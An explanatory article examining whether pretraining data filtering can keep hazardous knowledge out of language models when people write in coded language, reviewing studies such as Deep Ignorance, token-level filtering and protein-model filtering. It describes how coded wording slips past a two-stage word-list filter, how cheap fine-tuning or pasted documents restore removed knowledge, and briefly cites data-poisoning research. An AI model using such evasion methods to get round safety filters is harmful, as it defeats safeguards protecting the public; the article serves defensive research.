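# Can filtering training data remove dangerous knowledge that people write in code?

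## How training data is filtered and how people hide meaning

Pretraining data filtering is the practice of deleting chosen text from the material a language model learns from, so that the model doesn't learn what the text contains. Developers use it to remove pornography and abuse, as well as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. A filter can miss such text when people disguise its meaning. Suppose a developer wants to remove material about illegal gambling, and a forum post reads, "Fresh fish at the usual table, nine o'clock, bring chips." It looks like an invitation to dinner, but card players call a weak player a fish, and the post advertises an unlicensed poker game. A filter that searches for the words "poker", "bet" and "casino" would leave it in. The question is whether filtering can still keep a subject out of a model when people write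 about it this way.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model's weights start as random numbers, and a program repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or word fragment) in a very large body of text, the corpus. Facts that help with the prediction end up in the weights. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company began with 245 billion web pages, had 97 billion documents left after removing exact copies, and trained its model on 23.8 trillion tokens from the web and other sources. No staff could read that much text, so the filter has to be a program that uses little computation per document.

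Developers can also teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. But if they publish the weights, as the makers of "open-weight" models do, anyone can download the model and train the refusals away. Further training can't reactivate a capability that the model never learned, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available for such models. However, according to the same document, researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capability, so developers are partly guessing at what to delete.

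### Blocklists, classifiers and thresholds

A blocklist is a list of words or phrases, any one of which is enough for a program to delete a document or pass it on for a closer check. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested two blocklists on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, looking only at text that mentions people by name. One list came from a database of hate speech. Its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white", which appear in many harmless sentences. A blocklist matches strings of letters regardless of what the sentence means, so it can flag a wedding announcement and keep the poker invitation.

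To train a classifier, people or a stronger model label a set of texts as wanted or unwanted, and the classifier learns which patterns of wording go with each label. It then gives every new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer removes texts that score above a chosen threshold. Stranisci and Hardmeier used 0.8 for two of the three classifiers they tried. Because the score depends on the whole wording, a classifier can catch a text that contains no word on a blocklist. What it flags also depends on what its makers counted as unwanted. Of the sentences that one of the three classifiers flagged as harmful, another flagged only 35.8%.

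Some developers use a blocklist to flag suspicious documents, then run a classifier only on those, as in the 2025 Deep Ignorance pipeline. This saves a lot of computing, but a document with none of the listed words never reaches the classifier.

Two numbers describe how well a filter does. Recall is the share of all unwanted text that the filter catches. Precision is the share of the text it removes that really was unwanted. Suppose that 50 documents in a batch of 1,000 are about the target domain, the subject the developer wants the model not to learn. With invented but plausible figures, one classifier at three thresholds might do this:

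| Threshold | Unwanted, removed | Unwanted, missed | Harmless, removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 20 | 2 | 30/50 = 60% | 30/32 = 94% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 40/50 = 80% | 40/60 = 67% |
| 0.2 | 45 | 5 | 100 | 45/50 = 90% | 45/145 = 31% |

Lowering the threshold raises recall but lowers precision. Going from 0.5 to 0.2 catches five more unwanted documents and removes 80 more harmless ones, often on topics closely related to the target, such as ordinary biology in the case of a bioweapons filter. Deleting whole documents also removes useful text, because unwanted words often appear in otherwise useful pages, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out.

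Suppose that the five documents the filter still misses at a threshold of 0.2 are all like the poker invitation. The filter then has a recall of 100% on plain text and zero on disguised text, but the overall figure of 90% does not show the difference. Lowering the threshold further would hardly help, because the poker invitation scores about as high as any other dinner invitation, and the developer would have to delete those too. Recall can also be measured wrongly, because someone must first label the unwanted documents, and a labeller who takes the poker invitation for a dinner invitation will mark it harmless. If that happens with all five, the developer counts only 45 unwanted documents, all of them caught, and reports perfect recall.

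### What developers report

Most leading labs do some basic safety filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, but outsiders learn little about it. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 papers, mostly technical reports on English-language models, and sorted the filtering they found into eight strategies. None of the papers describes a model later than 2024. Three of the strategies select good text by taking it only from trusted sources such as Wikipedia, following links that Reddit users had voted up, or keeping pages that resemble a high-quality sample. The other five target harm through toxicity classifiers, word lists and similar rules, lists of banned web addresses, human reviewers, or an in-house "safety policy" that the developer mostly leaves undescribed. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a filter for ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3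 and Mixtral.

When a report does mention a filter, the description can be as brief as the line Google gave for its Gemma model, "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". C4, an early web corpus, was released in both filtered and unfiltered form so that others could check what had been removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier find that developers now tend not to disclose their filtering, with a few exceptions. In their own tests, one quality filter removed 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of those that word lists and toxicity classifiers had marked as harmful, so a general assurance about "quality" is weak evidence that harmful text was removed.

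Reflection AI's November 2026 report on Beam is long and mostly detailed, but it covers safety filtering during pretraining in only one paragraph. The company removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, and says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. The report gives neither precision nor recall for the harmful-content filter, but it gives a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 92.0% for a filter that catches garbled, endlessly repeating text in scanned pages. To get those figures, staff deliberately over-sampled pages likely to be bad, because bad pages are rare, and corrected for this afterwards. A developer could probably do the same for hazardous text, at least where labellers can recognise it.

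The Chinese developer Moonshot disclosed how removing data affected a finished model. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company took cyber-related data out of the training of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which then scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version trained without that precaution scored 90.5%. Such comparisons are rare at this scale, but this one does not test pretraining filtering. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot removed the data from mid-training, a shorter stage that follows pretraining, and from the reinforcement learning after it. The removal therefore did not filter out anything the underlying model had already learned about security from its main corpus.

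According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish alongside a model, often omit even how much data the developer filtered out and how much computing the filtering took. This leaves very little evidence about how well filters catch coded text, since a developer that does not publish the share of plainly worded hazards its filter catches is unlikely to publish that figure for disguised ones.

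### How people write around a filter

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering is hard partly because the internet contains many languages and because whether a text is harmful depends on its context. Both problems get worse when people use coded language, which is wording chosen to hide their meaning from censors, moderators or outsiders while keeping it clear to insiders.

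The most careful recent attempt to classify coded language is *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026). It presents CodedLang, a set of 7,744 Chinese-language restaurant reviews from Google Maps, 900 of which contain coded language. The title uses a real example. *Bù hǎo chī*, Chinese for "not tasty", sounds like *bào chī* when said quickly, and *bào chī* translates literally as "newspaper eat". A reviewer can use the phrase to warn Chinese-speaking diners without alerting an owner who relies on a translation program, which produces nonsense.

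Wan and colleagues sort such expressions into seven classes: two kinds of homophone, letters or phonetic symbols in place of characters, emoji, lookalike characters, sound-alikes borrowed from another language, and whole-sentence ciphers. Homophones account for 625 of the 961 class labels. The classes are based almost entirely on how a word sounds or looks, and none covers euphemisms or jokes.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, help to fill that gap. They surveyed 526 people, nearly all of them users of the Chinese social network Weibo and most of them young women and students, and listed 14 ways of getting a post past the censors. Several match Wan and colleagues' classes. Others work on meaning, such as code names and satire, and a few leave ordinary text behind altogether, for instance by turning the words into a picture and rotating it. Put together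 with the English-language habit of algospeak, coded language that social media users adopt to avoid automated moderation, the main types look like this:

| Type | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Euphemism | Replaces a blunt word with a softer or odder one | "unalive" for "kill" |
| In-group slang | Gives an ordinary phrase a private meaning | "Big White" for pandemic workers in white coveralls |
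| Homophone | Uses a word that sounds the same or nearly so | 炒鸡 (*chǎo jī*, "fried chicken") for 超级 (*chāo jí*, "super") |
| Altered spelling | Changes or splits the written form | 口乞 for 吃 ("eat") |
| Emoji | Puts pictures in place of words | emoji for "spicy chicken" (*là jī*) in place of 垃圾 (*lā jī*, "rubbish") |
| Abbreviation | Keeps only the initials | "tm" for 他妈 (*tā mā*, "damn") |
| Satire or allusion | Says something innocent and relies on the reader's knowledge of events | long strings of "good, good, good" on Weibo as mock praise during the protests of November 2022 |

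Some homophones produce a phrase that makes no literal sense, like 灰常 ("grey often") for 非常 ("very"), and the oddity might alert a filter, but "fried chicken" in a restaurant review looks normal. A developer could add known codes to a blocklist, but 111 of the 184 distinct coded expressions in CodedLang occur only once. The most frequent one, 滴, is also an ordinary word for "drip", so blocking it would also block harmless text. Satire has no particular word to add to the list.

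Wan and colleagues distinguish coded language from text that is merely hard for outsiders to understand. They count jargon, dialect and mixed languages as coded only if the writer has deliberately disguised the meaning by substituting sounds, shapes or symbols. Most of the recurring disagreements between their two annotators were about this distinction. One candidate, 里格楞, turned out to be plain Beijing dialect. The poker invitation would also fall outside their definition, because "fish" and "chips" are standard card-room words and the writer hides the meaning by choosing ones that also suit a dinner.

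A filter works on the text and has no access to the writer's intention, so it can miss technical shorthand that was absent from its training examples just as it can miss a deliberate code. The difference between the two matters once the filter improves, because only people who are hiding their meaning have a reason to change their wording in response.

Before building the full dataset, Wan and colleagues checked 5,391 US restaurant reviews by hand and found coded language in 19 of them, or 0.35%. The rate could be quite different elsewhere, such as on a forum where moderators delete posts every day. At a similar rate, a random sample of 1,000 documents would contain three or four coded ones, far too few for a developer to estimate what share its filter catches. Even strong language models that were told what to look for missed some of the coded reviews.

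Developers want to filter roughly two kinds of hazardous content. The first is technical knowledge, chiefly about biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, because a model might give users dangerous facts or methods. Cyberattacks are a difficult case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The second is community content: self-harm, hatred, illegal trade, pornography and gambling. People often post it on platforms that would delete it if they wrote plainly, so they have a reason to disguise it. With this content, developers are often less concerned about knowledge, the facts a model can state or use, than about propensity, a tendency to behave in some way, such as producing abuse.

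The disagreement over filtering is partly about how much hazardous text people write in code, and how much of that a good filter would miss. It is also about how long a filter stays effective, because one that recognises this year's vocabulary may not recognise next year's. People also disagree about what a model learns from the text that gets through. A few thousand disguised posts might teach it the hazardous subject, or only odd claims about the topic the posts pretend to discuss.

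## The case that filtering works

A cleverly worded prompt can get past trained refusals even when a developer keeps the weights private. People who favour filtering answer that nobody can extract knowledge that a model never learned. Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, said in a University of Oxford press release (2025) that a model trained on filtered data "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". EleutherAI argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that refusal training and input filters can only plausibly work where every user reaches the model through an interface that the developer monitors, which is not the case when people run a model on their own computers.

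All this assumes that a program can find the knowledge it is meant to delete. There is good reason to think it can for hazardous science, because virologists and chemists publish so that strangers can understand and repeat their work. They call a pathogen or a technique by its standard name because colleagues will search for that name, and textbooks then repeat it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from only a small subset of their training documents, which would make those facts easier to filter out than a propensity such as toxicity. On this view, euphemism and slang are a minor problem for a bioweapons filter, even if they would ruin a filter aimed at drug dealing. This argument is based on how scientists work, though, and still needs evidence from models.

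### A filter built from a word list

The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and Oxford. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep a model ignorant of what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, which means facts close to bioweapons work but harmless enough to study in the open. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as dual-use virology and the history of bioterrorism. The test's makers had also collected 24,453 documents as examples of what a model should forget, and O'Brien and colleagues used those to build their filter.

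Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, first extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents. A program then searched every document in the training corpus for these terms, which required no specialised chips. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about nine in ten, stayed in the corpus, and the rest went on to a second stage.

The second stage was a classifier, a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model well suited to sorting text. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents. Experts had labelled the biology texts, both hazardous and ordinary, and a language model had labelled the rest, which were general texts. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

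The two-stage design played a smaller part in the results than this description suggests. The researchers trained two main filtered models, which they called "strong" and "weak", alongside an unfiltered one for comparison:

| Model | Pretraining (500 billion tokens) | Mid-training (50 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Nothing removed | Nothing removed |
| Weak filter | Word list alone, 8.42% of documents removed | Word list, then classifier, 4.96% removed |
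| Strong filter | Word list alone, 8.42% of documents removed | Word list alone, 9.36% removed |

For both filtered models, the researchers filtered the main pretraining data with the word list alone, removing any document that contained two listed terms. In mid-training, where a classifier checked the flagged documents, the list flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier confirmed only 4.96%, clearing nearly half of those flagged. If the pretraining corpus had a similar mix, the word list removed a lot of harmless biology. The researchers deliberately chose to delete too much rather than let hazardous text through.

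The main result comes from about the simplest filter possible, which a writer could evade by avoiding a few technical terms. This makes it a useful test of the claim that scientists write plainly. If much hazardous biology appeared in documents with fewer than two of the listed terms, the filtered models should have learned some of it.

### How much the filtered models lost

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing among four options gives 25%. That score overstates the unfiltered model's knowledge, because always picking the longest answer gives 46%. The researchers therefore made two harder versions of the test. For the first, they removed the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second was a cloze test of 1,076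 questions, in which the model never saw the options side by side. The researchers instead measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, which makes it harder to score well by comparing the options.

Filtering reduced the models' scores on the cloze test to chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one, but not as low as models treated with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is applied after pretraining and disrupts a model's internal activity when a harmful topic comes up. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on a general knowledge test with the biology topics removed, and on three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

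A model's score can evidently rise a little even if the model has learned nothing dangerous or even true. In a side experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, rewrite the 24,453 documents with false information. They hoped that wrong beliefs would protect a model better than ignorance, but training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text made the models just familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

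The chance-level result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out knowledge learned in coded language. The word list, the exam and the examples of hazardous text all came from the same source and are in standard scientific English. A model that had learned a fact only under a private name might fail a question that used the proper one. The unfiltered model was also weak, so the filter had little knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues say that their models are not competitive with others of the same size. They regard missed and wrongly deleted documents as an engineering problem that better classifiers can reduce, rather than an inherent flaw in filtering.

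Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a wider range of weapons and got a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some, using its answers to WMDP questions as the harmful documents and its answers to ordinary science questions as the harmless ones. They graded the classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and equals 1 only if both are perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 when given written instructions about what counts as harmful, but it would have cost too much to run over a whole corpus. The team instead used a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples, which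 scored 0.94.

The team then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is Anthropic's headline 33% reduction. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Mathematics results were noisier, getting worse at some thresholds and better at others.

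Two-thirds of the above-chance performance remained after filtering, and the experiment does not show why. The filter may have missed documents, or the model may have worked out answers from permitted chemistry and biology. Team members checked the classifier's precision by reading samples of the documents it flagged, and found that they were the right kind of material. To check recall, they would have had to read documents it let through.

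A high test score doesn't guarantee that a filter will work on real training data. In one comparison, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added the top-scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier as a second step after the small one, and the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They tentatively attribute this to differences between real web documents and the model-written ones they had used for grading. Coded text probably differs from those model-written documents even more than ordinary web pages do.

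### Filtering words instead of documents

Both of these projects deleted whole documents. If a long article on sheep farming contains two sentences on treating an infected wound, a filter of this kind against medical knowledge has to either delete the whole article or keep those two sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford and the independent researcher Alec Radford argue that such short passages matter. They note that GPT-2, an early language model that Radford helped build, learned basic French from bits of French inside English documents.

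Their solution is to score every token separately and filter out only the unwanted ones. They tried two ways of doing this. In the first, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them, which keeps the surrounding sentences coherent. In the second, they also replace those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them and has a harder time learning what they mean.

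Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They wanted to make models bad at medicine while keeping them good at neighbouring subjects, especially biology. They trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. In one series of 521-million-parameter models, they varied the strictness of the filter so that it removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

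To compare results across model sizes, they calculated a slowdown: the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30, and token filtering with the placeholder gave more than 7,000.

The larger figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is best read as "very large". Computation in such experiments grows roughly with the square of model size, so the biggest model probably took about 900 times as much as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown then implies a comparison with an unfiltered model smaller than any Rathi and Radford trained, and they would have had to extend their curve downwards to reach it. They also acknowledge that predicting medical text is a test that favours their method, because the method works by not training models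 to predict such text. They therefore also gave the largest models questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US licensing exam. The filtered models scored around chance on both, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. When the models had to write out answers to consumers' health questions, a judging model rated the token-filtered ones as correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. Document filtering had a milder effect on these answers.

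Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The unfiltered models improved at medicine with size much faster than the filtered ones did, so the gap widened. This is surprising, because one might expect a more capable model to learn more from whatever the filter misses. If the trend continues, filtering should work even better on larger models, but the largest model tested was tiny by current standards, less than a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

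Rathi and Radford also found that the token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. They were testing a common worry that a model ignorant of a subject can't recognise which questions it should refuse. Earlier work on toxic language had found something similar to this problem. Filtering still worked with deliberately unreliable labels if they set a low threshold and used enough computation.

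### Putting the knowledge back

For a model with published weights, the harder test is whether it resists attempts to train the missing knowledge in. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on the same 24,453 biology documents from which they had drawn the word list, making two passes that totaled about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after the original training. They also still lacked the knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas the protection from circuit breaking wore off quickly. The Wikipedia result matters because companies routinely fine-tune open models for innocent purposes and could remove a weak safeguard by accident. Rathi and Radford similarly report that their medical models were ten times as robust to hostile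 fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after training.

A tenfold improvement can still be small in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.1% of the *Deep Ignorance* models' training data, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more. O'Brien and colleagues expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good data, and point out that the WMDP documents and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

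Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, consider the same attack cheap. They estimate that one full fine-tuning run of that kind takes about ten hours on a modern chip and costs around $50, and that undoing the safeguard costs under $100. These estimates assume that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model. The two groups mostly agree about the facts. Computing is cheap, and how well the safeguard holds depends on how hard the data is to get.

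Scientists write plainly, which helps a developer find and filter out the relevant papers with a word list, but an attacker can find the same papers that way and train the model on them. A filter would be hardest to undo where the dangerous text is rare, private or difficult to recognise, though the developer may also fail to filter text that is difficult to recognise. The attacker would still have to turn the papers into a good training set, and O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it does.

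Maiwald's group, which included staff of the AI Security Institute, tested filtering directly on protein language models. These models learn to fill in hidden parts of a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), they have sometimes cited filtering to justify this.

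Conditions in the experiment were close to ideal for filtering. People don't use euphemisms to disguise protein sequences, and the public database that the researchers used records which organism each protein comes from. They could therefore remove every entry labelled as viral, and in the strictest version they also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and compared each with an unfiltered model of the same size.

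Filtering weakened the models' predictions about viral proteins, as its advocates would expect. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations in these proteins with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly. Going from the smallest to the largest size raised the unfiltered model's correlation by 0.196 and the filtered model's by only 0.071. For non-viral proteins, the two gained almost exactly the same amount. As in the medical experiments, filtering had more effect on larger models. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, the model got worse at those families and largely kept its ability on the others, so training on the remaining families did not make up for the missing ones. But retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the damage, and the mutation predictions for influenza's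 family hardly changed.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had held back. Performance recovered almost completely within 1.4 billion tokens, compared with about 315 billion in pretraining. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, from around $1 at 150 million parameters, and the researchers think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They left out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable because most of it is public. In other tests, the filtered model regained some of its lost ability after training only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, but the unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead. Scale AI, reporting on a separate collaboration, also found that harmful knowledge can persist in filtered open biological models and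 that common techniques can recover it.

The protein filter removed practically everything it was meant to remove, so better detection would not have helped. Even a text filter that recognized every code word would probably not protect an open-weight model from someone with the right documents and a hundred dollars. But it can make dangerous knowledge harder to get for the much larger number of people who would download a model and just ask it questions.

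Attackers can also paste the missing information into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract alongside the question. Circuit breaking, which had been fragile under fine-tuning, largely prevented the models from using the abstract to answer, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection. No combination of defenses worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers add that a person who has already found the right paper may not get much extra help from a model that repeats it. That seems fair for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires combining information from many papers.

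The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. Outsiders can't freely fine-tune the model, and the company could connect it to a database of sensitive biology for vetted researchers while everyone else uses the filtered model alone. Filtering then serves as a backstop if someone gets past the model's refusals.

### Kimi and the hacking data

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger than any model in these experiments, and removing data had a much smaller effect on it. According to Maier, Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security content scattered through its general mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. The company removed the security content and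 tasks but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

In the test, the model received the source code and finished version of a program such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint. It had to exploit a recently disclosed flaw to run code of its own choosing, with the usual protections switched on. The removal lowered the success rate within three attempts from 90.5% to 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the previous model's score as 33%. The removal therefore eliminated 9.5 of the 57.5 percentage points that the new training would have added, or about a sixth.

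Moonshot argues in its defence that the model still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that defenders need such tools too. The result is weak evidence against pretraining filters, because the model kept whatever its base had learned in pretraining. Filters of any kind may also work poorly against hacking, since a model that reads and writes code very well can presumably find many flaws without having studied any text on how to attack them. To separate these two explanations, Moonshot would have to pretrain a second model of 2.8 trillion parameters without the security text, which would cost far more than repeating the later stages.

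## The case that coded language defeats filtering

The *Deep Ignorance* word list worked because virologists call things by their standard names. The case against filtering starts with people who have a reason not to, and goes roughly like this:

1. People who expect to be censored avoid the words they think the censor is looking for.
2. Developers build their filters from plainly worded text and test them on more of the same.
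3. What a filter misses is therefore not a random sample of the unwanted text. It comes mainly from the communities whose knowledge the developer most wanted to keep out.
4. A capable model can learn a subject from a small amount of text.

If all this is true, the model learns the hazardous subject anyway, while the developer's tests suggest that the filter is working.

The claims about how people write, how developers test and how much text a model needs are all empirical. The claim that missed text is concentrated in dangerous communities follows only if the people who write in code are the ones with dangerous knowledge, which is another empirical assumption. Diners who write "newspaper eat" in a restaurant review, for example, write in code but have no knowledge a developer would want to remove. The argument also leaves out that the model has to work out what the coded text means.

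There is good evidence that people disguise what they write on social media to evade moderators. Hardly anyone writes a forum post with a pretraining filter in mind, so these disguises will help defeat a filter only if the developer and the moderators block some of the same words. They probably do for drugs and self-harm. The overlap is doubtful for biology, since platforms are unlikely to delete posts that mention "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells), which is on the *Deep Ignorance* list.

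### What the tests leave out

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out scientific keywords that were unlikely to appear in general text, then confirm that each keyword, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. This left 6,178 terms. Both steps help the filter avoid removing too much harmless text, but they also keep everyday words off the list, and people often build codes out of everyday words.

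The finished list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set of scientific papers and versions of them that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. O'Brien and colleagues worried that this set was too narrow, so they added ordinary web pages labelled by a language model. But they took those pages from ones the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. The published figures are consistent with this, as they imply that the list missed about 194 hazardous documents both before and after the researchers added about 1,000 hazardous web pages. The test therefore can't show what share of hazardous web pages, coded or not, the list misses.

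Some developers train filters on the language of the communities they worry about. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, was trained on posts from Reddit communities that the site had banned for abuse. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested it on sentences from Common Crawl, alongside a list of slurs, a list of sexual terms and a general toxicity classifier. All four filters let through an advertisement for cannabis gummies and another for "call girls in Hyderabad", while the toxicity classifier flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart.

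Stranisci and colleagues also ran three guardrails, models that developers use to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. One guardrail marked 2,948 of them as toxic or demeaning, the kind of harm that three of the filters target. Many of these could be false alarms, because human annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged sentences in a smaller sample. The audit supports the idea that misses follow a pattern, since whole kinds of content get through when they lack the expected words. But it is weak evidence about codes, because the gummy seller openly named the drug and the dose, and none of the four filters was designed to catch drug adverts.

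### One message through a two-stage filter

Suppose some poultry keepers want to hide an outbreak of Newcastle disease, a viral illness of birds, from inspectors who might cull their flocks. In plain words, one keeper might write, "Three of my hens have Newcastle disease virus, so I've given the others the inactivated vaccine." Both "newcastle disease virus" and "inactivated vaccine" are on the *Deep Ignorance* list, and two listed terms are enough to send the message to the classifier. The classifier removes a document if any part of it scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold is very cautious, so the classifier might well delete this harmless message.

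Now suppose she writes, "Three of the ladies have the Geordie cough, so I've given the others the sleepy jab." (A Geordie is someone from Newcastle.) The program finds no listed terms, so it keeps the message for training without sending the thread to the classifier. A good classifier could perhaps have worked out what the cough is from the rest of the thread, where people may have mentioned twisted necks and soft-shelled eggs. In *Deep Ignorance*, 91.58% of pretraining documents had fewer than two listed terms, so about 375 million documents entered the corpus after only a word search.

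She only has to disguise one of the two terms. If she writes "Newcastle disease virus" and "sleepy jab", the message contains only one listed term, so the program keeps it.

A developer could close this gap by sending every document to the classifier. Based on the computation that O'Brien and colleagues report, and assuming that unflagged documents are about as long as flagged ones, this would raise the computation used for filtering from 0.83% to about 3.5% of that used in training. That increase is acceptable for a serious hazard. But it would help only if the classifier could interpret "Geordie cough", and a classifier trained on virology papers has had little training in interpreting coded terms.

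### What coded text does to recall

Let c be the share of unwanted documents that people have written in code. The filter's overall recall is then an average of its recall on plain text and its recall on coded text, weighted by how common each is:

overall recall = (1 − c) × recall on plain text + c × recall on coded text

As an illustration, take a recall of 98% on plain text, as in the *Deep Ignorance* test, and an invented 20% on coded text. If a tenth of the unwanted documents are coded, overall recall is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 20% = 90.2%. For 10,000 unwanted documents, different coded shares give:

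| Coded share (c) | Overall recall | Plain documents missed | Coded documents missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 1% | 97.2% | 198 | 80 | 278 |
| 10% | 90.2% | 180 | 800 | 980 |
| 50% | 59.0% | 100 | 4,000 | 4,100 |

Although recall is still 90.2%, the model now trains on about five times as much unwanted text as it would if none were coded, and more than four-fifths of that text is in code. Improving the filter on plain text would help little, because 800 coded documents would remain even if it caught every plainly worded one.

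Coded text also increases the share of documents missed by a larger proportion for a good filter than for a poor one. If recall on plain text were only 80%, putting a tenth of the documents in code would raise the share missed from 20% to 26%, an increase of less than a third.

The formula counts every document equally, though a coded post may teach a model much less than a plain one. It also doesn't account for which documents get through. A filter that misses 2% of virology documents at random leaves the model with a few scattered pages on many topics, but one that misses everything posted on one forum might leave it with a small topic almost complete.

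### How little text is enough

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case that small amounts of missed text matter. They argue that larger models learn more from each example, so even a little mislabelled text could give them dangerous capabilities. They add that filters cheap enough to run on a whole corpus miss harmful content that takes context to understand. This is close to the argument about coded language, but they don't mention slang or euphemism. They address labelling errors in general, and propose confining the hazardous knowledge to one part of the model and then deleting that part.

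People who argue that coded language defeats filtering rely partly on *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). In that study, researchers corrupted models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with nearly the same number of malicious documents each time. However, deliberately planting a behaviour in a model is quite different from a model accidentally picking up a body of knowledge.

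In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford similarly suggest that filtering might become more effective as models grow, up to some point, and then less effective once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through. They found that filtering became more effective with model size, though only for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

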